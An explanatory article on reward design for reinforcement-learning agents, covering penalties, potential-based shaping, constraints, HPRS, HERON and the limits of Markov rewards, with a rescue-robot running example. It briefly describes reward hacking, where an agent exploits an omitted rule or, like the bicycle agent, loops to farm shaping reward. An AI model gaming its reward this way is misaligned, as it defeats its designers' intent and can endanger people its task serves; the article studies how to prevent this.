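# Reward design: training reinforcement-learning agents to follow human specifications of how a task is done

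## Tasks, rewards and specifications of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical signal. Reward design means writing the reward function, which determines what earns reward and how much, so that an agent that maximises reward behaves as its designer wanted.

Designers usually care about how an agent does its task as well as whether it finishes. For example, a hospital wants its delivery robot to keep out of the way of trolleys while delivering parcels. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) call such requirements *behaviour specifications* in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*. One of their test environments, a small simulated disaster area, will serve as a running example.

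### The rescue robot

A single robot on a grid has to bring all the scattered food and medical supplies to a delivery point. The sample map is six cells by six, with two items of each type, a school as the delivery point, and nine hazard cells. The robot can move up, down, left or right, pick up an item, or drop it. It earns 30 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every time step.

The robot should also follow two behaviour specifications. It should finish delivering one type of supply before starting on the other, and it should stay out of the hazard zones while carrying supplies, though it may cross them empty-handed.

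Researchers model a problem like this as a *Markov decision process*, which has these parts:

- The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment: the map with whatever supplies remain on it, the robot's position, and what it is holding.
- The action $a$ is one of the robot's six moves.
- The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Pick", for example, only changes anything if the robot stands on the same cell as an item.
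- The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
- The horizon $h$ caps the number of steps.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards in it:

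$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent normally starts without knowing $T$, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

With $\gamma = 1$, the value that Qian and colleagues used for the rescue robot, four deliveries in 42 steps earn $4 \times 30 - 42 = 78$ points, and the same deliveries in 50 steps earn 70. Only the step penalty makes the robot hurry. A discount below 1 has a similar effect without any penalty. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.86 for an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 for one that needs 17. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximises only the next reward.

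All of this takes $R$ as given. The field has mostly accepted this because of the "reward hypothesis", the conjecture that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Even if the conjecture holds, someone still has to find the right rewards for a given goal.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a problem of its own. They kept apart two quantities that most work on reinforcement learning treats as one. The first is the reward, which the agent maximises. The second is the *fitness* $F$, which is the designer's own measure of how well the agent does. If $A$ is the training procedure, so that $A(R)$ is the policy that comes out of training on $R$, then the designer's problem is to find

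$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(A(R)).$$

In practice, the designer proposes a reward function, trains a policy on it, scores the policy, and tries again. In the version that Qian and colleagues use, the designer can consult $F$ only by submitting a policy, so testing each reward function requires a training run. $F$ need not be a formula. In one of their studies, 30 people watched videos of trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well each had followed the written requirements, and those ratings served as $F$.

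The 2009 definition was somewhat broader than the formula above. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole history of learning, including early mistakes, and averaged over a range of environments. A reward that gets an agent to a decent policy quickly can therefore score higher than one that leads to a slightly better policy much later.

A designer who can score behaviour could simply give the agent that score as its reward, setting $R = F$. Singh and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to the fitness. Drinking adds nothing to the fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going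 back to the water to keep eating.

The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the agent's four possible states: hungry, thirsty, both or neither. Agents learned under each function for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The experimenters also searched over learning rates and amounts of random exploration for every reward function, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a low score.

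The best reward function in the search looked like this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. Its two entries differ by 0.04, which is a penalty for thirst that the fitness does not include. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04 and fell when it was smaller or larger. With a large penalty, agents avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

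In the long run the penalty should be unnecessary. The agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that converges in the limit on the best policy for whatever reward it receives. An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink, because it has to drink before it can eat. But these agents had a finite life, and every step counted. The small penalty for thirst probably helped by giving immediate feedback about a condition whose damage otherwise shows up several moves later, when the agent reaches the food. This was a toy experiment, and it relied on an exhaustive search that no robot designer could carry out in practice, but it shows that the designer's score is not always the best reward to train on.

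Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, offered a general explanation: a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because the agent is limited. In one of their experiments a simulated bird hunts worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. They compared four agents by worms eaten per step:

| Agent | Worms per step |
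|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Able to remember where it has already looked | 0.1153 |

The agent with the "correct" reward ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, far worse than chance. The best reward mostly rewarded the bird for trying actions it had not taken recently in its current position, and only a little for eating. This crude substitute for memory recovered well over half of what real memory would have given.

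In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A modified reward helped most at intermediate planning depths and gave no benefit once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's goal. If so, this reason for separating reward from fitness weakens as learning algorithms improve.

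Many reward functions share the same optimal behaviour, but agents may learn it faster from some than from others. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) found in its experiments that, for instance, penalising every step led to faster learning than rewarding arrival at the goal. The rescue robot's reward function combines a penalty for each step with a reward for reaching the goal.

Reward and fitness also differ because the designer often cannot write the fitness down, a problem that better algorithms do not solve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the usual situation with two functions: $r^*$, which represents what the designer prefers, and $\hat{r}$, a proxy that only approximates $r^*$ and that the agent optimises. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds that the designer may observe more than the agent does. Suppose a supervisor watching the rescue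 site from above can see that a floor is about to give way. If the robot's state contains no information about floors, no reward computed from that state can penalise walking on one.

Designers should treat these two gaps in opposite ways. Singh and colleagues added the thirst penalty deliberately, and fitness rose. When a designer leaves out a hazard rule by mistake, a capable agent may earn high reward through the behaviour the rule would have forbidden, which researchers call reward hacking.

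### Task reward and behaviour specifications

For the rescue robot, the 30 points per delivery and the charge per step make up the *task reward*. A *specification reward* comes on top to make the robot follow the two behaviour specifications, and the agent trains on the sum:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{spec}}.$$

Qian and colleagues separate the task reward from the specification reward partly because they require different amounts of work. A designer can write the task reward once and reuse it for every customer, but each new set of requirements needs its own specification reward, so the work grows with the number of behaviours people ask for.

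Training on the task reward alone produces little of the desired behaviour. Qian and colleagues trained five policies this way. One happened to score full marks on the order of deliveries, and none did on keeping out of the hazard zones. They also trained policies with hand-written rewards for both requirements, and most of those scored full marks on both. Subtracting the specification scores from their published totals leaves an average task reward of about 79 for the policies trained on the task reward alone and 78 for those trained with the hand-written rewards. Obeying both rules takes the robot roughly one extra step in forty, which is well within the noise. Because the task reward is nearly the same whether or not the robot follows the rules, the incentive to follow them has to come from another source.

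Behaviour specifications for long tasks come in three kinds. Some concern *which* subtasks the agent performs; for example, a commander might tell the robot to leave the food for a second team. Others concern the *order* of the subtasks, such as finishing one type of supply before starting the other. The rest, including the hazard rule, concern the *manner* in which the agent carries out a subtask. Reinforcement-learning researchers often represent a subtask as an "option", which has its own policy and stopping condition. Qian and colleagues use two more environments with similar requirements. In one, a household robot moves apples and eggs to a sink and should alternate between them. In the other, a kitchen agent makes a salad and should chop the tomatoes first, then the onions, then the lettuce.

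Task and specification are less clearly separate in practice than in the formula. In the kitchen, the agent has to chop the vegetables before it can combine them, so that order is part of the task. Chopping tomatoes before onions is only a preference, so it belongs in the specification. The designer has to decide where to put each requirement, and for a stricter customer could count the salad as finished only if the tomatoes were chopped first.

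Specifications also tend to include conditions that are easy to overlook. The household robot should stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool when it is fetching or placing an egg, but it may pass at any distance with an apple. "Finish one type first" needs an exception too, because once the last food parcel is in, the robot has to switch to another type. People supply such exceptions without noticing, but a reward function contains only what someone wrote into it. If the designer forgets "while carrying", the robot will make unnecessary detours when its hands are empty.

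### Other ways to convey a requirement

People can also specify behaviour in ways other than writing a reward function. With *demonstrations*, a person steers the robot through some deliveries, and the learning algorithm either copies the actions or, in inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain them. With *preference comparisons*, a person picks the better run from each of several pairs, and the algorithm fits a reward function to the choices. Developers of language models use this method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. With *corrections*, the person intervenes while the agent is working, for example by stopping the robot at the edge of a hazard zone and sending it round. With *run-time instructions*, the policy takes a goal $g$ as an extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and the person states the requirement when it applies, provided that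 training has prepared the policy for that kind of instruction.

Several of these approaches still produce a reward function, but the person provides evidence about the reward instead of the formula itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, because the designer wrote it with particular training situations in mind.

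Evidence of the intended behaviour, such as demonstrations, can fit several different rules. Ten demonstrations in which the loaded robot walks round the hazard zones are compatible with "avoid hazards while carrying", with "always avoid hazards", and perhaps with "keep to the left". A written rule specifies which one is meant, and another person can read it and object to it before the robot moves. However, its writer has to anticipate every situation.

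Because of that trade-off, Qian and colleagues recommend a written reward where requirements are fairly stable and the same agent will do similar work many times, so that the effort of designing it is spread over many uses. It would suit a rescue service with one safety code and a hundred similar call-outs, but a commander whose priorities change by the hour would do better with instructions and corrections. Qian and colleagues see the approaches as complementary, but leave the study of how they interact to future work.

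According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), any written reward assumes that there is a single best behaviour to learn and that the environment will stay much as the designer described it. The second assumption is more likely to fail for the rescue robot. The robot can in principle handle hazard zones that move from one site to the next, because the map is part of the state and the designer can vary it during training. Floodwater is a problem if the designer never thought of it, because neither the state nor the reward will have a term for it.

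## Adding a requirement to a reward: weights, shaping and constraints

When the reward is split into $R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{spec}}$, the designer still has to write the second term, usually as a penalty that subtracts a fixed number of points each time the agent breaks the rule. If the penalty is too small, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the agent gives up the task to avoid the penalty. There may be no value in between that avoids both problems.

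### Penalties and their weights

Take a simplified rescue robot with one parcel to deliver and no discounting. Delivery pays 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and each hazard cell on the route costs $w$. The robot can also stop at once, which pays 0. The designer's rule is "avoid hazards if a safe route exists, but deliver regardless". Here is what the robot earns on three maps:

| Map | Route through hazards | Safe route | The robot obeys the rule if |
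|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 steps, 2 hazard cells: $9.4 - 2w$ | 10 steps: 9.0 | $w > 0.2$ |
| B | 6 steps, 2 hazard cells: $9.4 - 2w$ | 30 steps: 7.0 | $w > 1.2$ |
| C | 12 steps, 10 hazard cells: $8.8 - 10w$ | None | $w < 0.88$ |

On Map A the detour takes four extra steps, which lose the robot 0.4 points, so the penalties for the two hazard cells must total more than 0.4. On Map B the detour loses 2.4 points, so $w$ must be above 1.2. On Map C the robot can only cross the hazards or stop, so it delivers only if $8.8 - 10w$ is above zero, which requires $w$ below 0.88. No single weight therefore makes the robot follow the rule on all three maps. A designer who tested only on A and C might choose $w = 0.5$. On a map like B, the robot would then walk through the hazards for 8.4 points rather than around them for 7.0.

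The weight sets how hazard cells trade off against steps and deliveries. At $w = 0.5$, avoiding one hazard cell is worth five extra steps, and a delivery is worth crossing twenty hazard cells. The rule instead ranks delivery first, avoiding hazards second and saving steps last, however long the detour.

The designer can avoid this by spreading the numbers further apart. With a delivery reward of 20, any $w$ between 1.2 and 1.88 works on all three maps. Some such combination always exists for maps of a known size. A route across a six-by-six map that never revisits a cell has at most 35 steps, so at $w = 3.5$ the penalty for a single hazard cell outweighs the penalty for the longest detour. With nine hazard cells on the map, the worst crossing loses 35 points, which is less than a delivery reward of 40. Larger maps need larger numbers, so the designer has to know the size of the largest map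 in advance.

Alternatively, the designer can make the penalty conditional. The map is part of the state, so the reward function could search it and charge for hazards only where a safe route exists. With that condition, $w = 1.3$ gives the right behaviour on A, B and C. But the designer has to notice the need for the condition, and the reward function now has to solve part of the robot's planning problem. (Some preferences fit no scalar reward at all, with or without conditions.)

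With several requirements, good weights become much harder to find. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a simulated video-game character. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Its reward was

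$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_1 \mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_2 \mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_3 \mathbf{1}[\text{no energy}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the scale of the task reward to ten times that scale, and trained a policy for three million steps on every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven policies obeyed it and several also did the task well. With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 policies did both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did.

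Good weights may still exist, since the search tried only seven values per weight and a finer or cleverer search might have found some. But each new requirement multiplied the number of training runs by seven while the share of usable combinations shrank. The choice of requirement also matters. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, whereas the lava lay in the way of the goal. Designers who tune weights by hand avoid running a full grid, but they make other mistakes.

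### Potential-based shaping

Designers also add reward to help an agent learn. A robot rewarded only for deliveries gets no reward until it makes one by accident, so a designer might also reward each step towards the delivery point. This extra reward can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely.

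Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this danger. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives every state a number, for example minus the distance to the delivery point. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

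$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only the first and last terms. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero in every final state, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which is best, therefore stays the same. At $\gamma = 1$, a loop like the cyclist's earns no net shaping reward, because the agent loses whatever it gained by the time it returns to where the loop began.

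The zero in the final states is essential. Without it, a robot that stopped next to the delivery point would keep its reward for getting close, and stopping there might earn more than delivering.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a potential difference is the only change that is safe in every environment. With any other addition, a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't be sure that the agent's best policy will still be good for the original task.

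This guarantee is a limitation for behaviour specifications, because shaping can help a robot learn a rule that the reward already contains but cannot add a new one. Suppose the designer gives hazard cells a potential of $-w$ and every other cell a potential of 0. The robot loses reward when it enters a hazard and regains it when it leaves, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. On Map B the short route still earns 9.4 and the detour 7.0, so the robot walks through the hazards whatever the value of $w$. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains, an ordinary reward depends on a quality itself, while a potential-based one depends only on improvement in it.

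How much shaping helps depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts from values based on the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values, which experience gradually overwrites.

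Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the benefit also depends on the initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards, and they derive a simple shift of the potential that increases the benefit. Adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward for a step between two such states by $-(1-\gamma)c$. Actions that the agent has already tried then look better or worse than untried ones, even though the potential ranks those states in the same order as before.

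Potential-based shaping is less useful for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to high return. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that such shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

Other forms of extra reward can slow learning even when they leave the right policy optimal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tested this with Q-learning in a corridor of 60 states. An agent that received the same reward at each of 19 subgoals learned more slowly than one with no subgoal rewards. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal sped up learning.

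Gupta and colleagues propose letting an algorithm decide how much of the designer's extra reward to use. An inner loop trains a policy on a blend of the task reward and the extra reward. An outer loop scores that policy by the task reward alone and adjusts the blend. If the extra reward makes the policy earn less task reward, the outer loop can cut its weight to zero. This protects the designer against a bad hint about how to do the task. But it would also remove a hazard penalty on Map B, because obeying the rule there lowers the task reward by 2.4 points.

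### Constraints

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the requirements stay separate from the task reward. Each requirement $k$ has a cost function $C_k(s,a)$ and a limit $d_k$, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return from the task reward and $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total cost.

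Roy and colleagues recommend a cost that equals 1 when the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. They average it over time steps, so the limit is a rate. A designer who wants the agent in lava at most 1% of the time sets $d = 0.01$ and doesn't have to decide how many points a step in lava is worth.

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

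$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, with the multipliers $\lambda_k$ held at their current values. Then each multiplier changes according to how well the policy is keeping to the limit:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big),$$

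where $\eta$ is a step size. If the agent spends 5% of its time in lava against a limit of 1%, the multiplier rises by $0.04\eta$ and lava becomes more expensive. Once the agent is within the limit, the multiplier falls, and training can concentrate on the task.

A multiplier is therefore a penalty weight that the algorithm finds for itself, and the trouble with the three maps comes back in another form. Suppose that the maps are equally common. A robot that follows the rule crosses 0, 0 and 10 hazard cells on them, so the designer allows an average of 10/3 per episode. The policy with the highest task return under that limit does not follow the rule:

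| | Map A | Map B | Map C | Hazard cells, all maps | Task return, all maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following policy | Safe route | Safe route | Always delivers | 10 | 24.8 |
| Constrained optimum | Safe route | Through hazards | Delivers 4 times in 5 | 10 | 25.44 |

The shortcut on Map B gains 1.2 points per hazard cell, and a delivery on Map C gains 0.88 per cell. The robot therefore uses two cells of its allowance on B and has eight left for C, where a delivery needs ten. The multiplier settles at 0.88, which makes delivering and stopping on Map C equally good, and the robot picks between them at random. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a constrained one may not have an optimal policy without randomness.

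As with the weighted penalty, the repair is to count hazard cells only on maps with a safe route. The designer then sets the limit at or near zero. A limit of exactly zero is awkward in training because the cost is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. For lava, Roy and colleagues used a limit of 1% in their smaller environment and 0.1% in a larger one.

The experiments tested five requirements: looking at the marker, staying off lava, keeping under a speed limit, keeping energy up, and not jumping too much. Agents given any one of these learned to satisfy it and reach the goal within three million steps.

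In another test, Roy and colleagues required that the agent never touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this requirement with a limit the agent could meet. By then the multiplier had grown so large that training collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the task reward always add up to 1.

When trained with all five requirements at once, the agent met every one but failed completely to reach the goal. While an agent is still violating requirements, the rescaled multipliers leave almost no weight on the task. Once it finds a way to behave that meets them all, it can hardly improve at the task without violating one again.

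Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. With that addition, it satisfied all five requirements and did the task. It learned faster still when the multiplier for success could also raise the weight on the ordinary task reward, which gives feedback at every step. The same method worked with four requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, although training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

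These results support the claim that limits are easier to set than weights, but the designer still has to do some tuning. In preliminary trials, for instance, multipliers overshot their targets when they changed too often based on old data.

A limit on an average also doesn't limit each episode. A robot with a 1% limit on time in lava could make 99 clean trips and spend all of the hundredth in lava. It could also lower its rate by wandering outside the lava, unless the task reward discourages delay. The limit also applies only to the finished policy. During training, the agent has to break the rule to learn the penalty for breaking it. Much research on constrained reinforcement learning tries to keep agents within limits throughout training, but Roy and colleagues set that problem aside, which is reasonable for a video game but would not be for a robot learning in a real hospital.

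Researchers have since applied the approach to larger models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to an algorithm used to train language models. It cites Roy and colleagues alongside work on constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback and on safety constraints for robot-control models.

### Ranking the requirements

The rule for the three maps is a ranking, and some methods let the designer give a ranking directly. *HPRS* (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping; Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) ranks requirements in three classes, with safety first, then the target, which is the task itself, and then comfort. In one of its examples, a car on a track must never hit the walls (safety) and should complete a lap (target). It should also drive near the centre, stay between a minimum and a maximum speed, steer gently, and send smooth commands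 (comfort). These requirements can conflict, because a car that never slows down and never steers sharply will hit the wall on a tight bend.

Each requirement $\varphi$ has a score $r(\varphi, s)$ between 0 and 1. Safety scores are all or nothing, and the others are graded. The method combines the scores into a potential by multiplying each one by the scores of everything more important. For the car, with $r_S$ for safety, $r_T$ for the target and $r_i$ for the five comfort requirements, this gives

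$$\Psi(s) = r_S + r_S\, r_T + r_S\, r_T \sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i.$$

A safe car halfway round the lap, with 0.8 on every comfort score, has a potential of $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.5$. If the car touches the wall, its potential drops to 0, however smooth the ride. Comfort counts for more as the lap progresses, and the designer doesn't have to choose any weights.

The agent trains on $R + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$, where $R$ is 1 when the car reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and hitting a wall ends the episode. Berducci and colleagues tested this in eight simulated environments. They report faster learning than with rival methods and better scores on a measure that gives 1 point for safety, half a point for reaching the target and up to a quarter for comfort. The measure ranks these in the same order as HPRS does, so methods with other priorities are at a disadvantage. The agents improved on comfort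 where it was compatible with safety and the target, and ignored it elsewhere. In one environment, for example, a cart balancing a pole has to let the pole tip far enough to pass under an obstacle. Berducci and colleagues also ran trained policies on physical model racing cars.

The agents' more comfortable driving is puzzling, because HPRS is a form of potential-based shaping and provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reward $R$ contains the target, and the end of the episode enforces safety, but comfort appears only in the potential. By the telescoping argument, the comfort term should make no difference to a fully trained agent.

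Part of the answer is probably that the proof assumes no discounting, while the training settings listed for four of the environments use $\gamma = 0.99$. With a discount, the $\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$ terms no longer cancel. If the training code used the formula as printed, each state along the way left a net reward of $(1 - \gamma)\Psi(s)$, or one hundredth of its potential, before the usual discounting. The agent also keeps some reward for finishing comfortably, because the potential in the final state is not zero. These leftover rewards mean that the guarantee does not quite hold, which may be why the comfort requirements work.

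The fixed order of classes causes a different problem for the rescue robot. If the designer classes hazards as a safety matter, the episode ends at the first hazard cell, so the robot can never deliver on Map C. Classing them as comfort gives the right order, but the rule then relies on those small leftover rewards.

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, leave the order to the designer. Their method, HERON, starts from signals that the environment already measures, such as queue length at a traffic light, and the designer ranks these by importance. HERON then compares pairs of runs. If two runs differ on the top signal by more than a margin, the better one wins. If they do not, the comparison moves to the next signal, and HERON discards pairs that no signal separates. A neural network learns a reward function $R_\phi$ from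 the results by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau_{\text{win}}) - R_\phi(\tau_{\text{lose}})\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a run and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss is small when the winner has the higher total reward. This is the procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the ranking in place of the person who compares the runs.

Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with weighted sums on four kinds of task:

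- For traffic lights at four junctions, an established formula with six weighted terms served as the score. Agents trained with HERON scored higher than agents trained on weighted sums, and higher even than agents trained on the scoring formula itself. Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents gave a similar result.
- For writing programs, the gain was small. Given 50 attempts per problem, the model trained with HERON solved 10.19% of a standard set of problems, against 9.81% for the best rival.
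- For a small language model, HERON ranked correctness over helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Automated judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 65% of the time on average, against 57% for the better of two weighted sums. The weighted sums used a different training algorithm, however, so the ranking may not deserve all the credit.
- For four simulated robots whose signals had no clear order, HERON did as well as a weighted sum or better. On one of them it reached only 0.62, against 0.94 for the true reward.

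HERON also needed less tuning. In the traffic task, an automated search over unrestricted weights found good policies but took 5 to 15 times as many tuning rounds. Because HERON uses only which run is better, it also performed well when the experimenters changed the cars' speed limit halfway through training, a change that disrupted training with the weighted sums. However, training with HERON took about 25% longer.

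HERON's weak point is the margin. Bukharin and colleagues set it to the standard deviation of each signal, and in the traffic task they found that any margin from zero to twice that value worked. The choice matters more on the three maps. Suppose the designer ranks delivery over hazard cells over steps, and the data contain each route on Maps A and B once, plus one delivery and one immediate stop on Map C. The standard deviation of the hazard count is then about 3.5, because of the ten hazard cells on Map C. On Map B, the two routes differ by only two hazard cells, so HERON treats them as tied, compares steps instead, and prefers the route through the hazards. On Map A, the hazard counts and step counts are both too close, so HERON discards the pair. With a hazard margin below two cells, it would get both maps right.

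Margins can also make the comparisons go in a circle. Suppose three runs of the traffic lights pass 100, 106 and 112 cars, the margin is 10, and the runs with fewer cars have clearly shorter queues. The first run beats the second on queues, the second beats the third on queues, and the third beats the first on cars. No reward function can fit all three comparisons, so the learned one must get at least one wrong.

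### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know before training starts.

| Method | What the designer supplies | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties | A price for each violation, in points of task reward | The price suits some situations and not others |
| Potential-based shaping | A guess at which states are promising | The requirement has no effect on the best policy |
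| Constraints | A test for each behaviour and a limit on how often it may occur | Violations pile up in a few episodes, or the agent neglects the task |
| HPRS | A class for each requirement and a measure of how nearly each state satisfies it | The fixed order is wrong for the task |
| HERON | A ranking of signals that the environment measures | The margin hides small but important differences |

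A limit is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. A hospital manager can decide whether a robot may block a corridor 1% of the time, but can't judge whether a penalty of 0.37 is right. A ranking is also easy to check if the requirements really have an order. Bukharin and colleagues recommend HERON only for tasks where several signals are easy to measure and a person can rank them. For signals of nearly equal importance, they suggest randomly swapping the order when comparing runs.

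Weights still make sense when the designer wants a trade-off. A courier company may be willing to use a little more fuel to save an hour, and a limit or a ranking would express that badly. In his thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concludes that no solution is universal and that designers have to match the tool to the application.

Designers can also combine constraints and shaping in one task. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) writes the safety requirements as constraints and uses the HPRS potential only for the target and comfort requirements. Safety then no longer depends on how its score compares with the target and comfort scores, and the shaped reward still gives the agent feedback at every step.

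## What a single reward function can and cannot express

For some requirements, no reward function of the usual kind is correct, so a designer who keeps adjusting the reward will not find one that works.

The assumption goes back to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 conjecture that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines the conjecture phrase by phrase. Accepting it means accepting that one number is enough, that adding it up over time gives the right total, and that only the average total matters. Most learning algorithms also require the reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Sutton's wording does not include this restriction.

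### Alternating apples and eggs

The household robot has two apples and two eggs to bring to the sink, and it should alternate between them. Suppose its state records how many of each are in the sink, but not the order in which they arrived. When the sink holds one of each, the robot should bring an apple next if the egg came last, and an egg if the apple did. The state is the same in both cases, so a Markov reward function must give the same reward for bringing an apple in either case.

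No choice of reward values avoids this. Of the six possible orders for delivering two apples (A) and two eggs (E), only AEAE and EAEA alternate. Suppose the sink already holds one of each. Let $y_{AE}$ be the reward for then delivering an apple followed by an egg, and $y_{EA}$ the reward for delivering the egg first.

- AEAE and AEEA start the same way, so AEAE earns more only if $y_{AE} > y_{EA}$.
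- EAEA and EAAE start the same way, so EAEA earns more only if $y_{EA} > y_{AE}$.

Both conditions cannot hold. Discounting does not help, because it cannot make the better ending depend on how the robot began.

The designer can still get an alternating robot by fixing the order. Suppose the robot loses a point whenever it delivers an egg while the numbers in the sink are equal, and whenever it delivers a type that is already ahead. The six orders then score as follows:

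| Order | Alternates? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AEAE | Yes | 0 |
| EAEA | Yes | −2 |
| AEEA | No | −1 |
| EAAE | No | −1 |
| AAEE | No | −1 |
| EEAA | No | −2 |

A robot trained optimally on this reward delivers AEAE, as the customer asked. But EAEA follows the rule just as well and ties for the worst score. If someone has already put an egg in the sink, the robot adds two apples in a row, because adding an apple earns more reward whenever the sink holds equal numbers of apples and eggs.

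Some rules about order don't need memory, because the state already records what they depend on. For example, suppose the rescue robot should finish delivering one type of supply before starting the other. If it has delivered one food parcel and no medicine, the state shows that it started with food, so the reward function can penalize delivering medicine next.

### One compliant policy or the whole specification

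The best policy under the fixed-order reward follows the rule, so the reward *induces* a compliant policy. To *express* the specification, the reward would have to score every compliant run above every non-compliant one, which it does not.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action. But this requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent little to learn.

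Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A robot halfway to the optimum should at least be better than one a quarter of the way there, and a reward that ranks EAEA below AAEE doesn't guarantee this.

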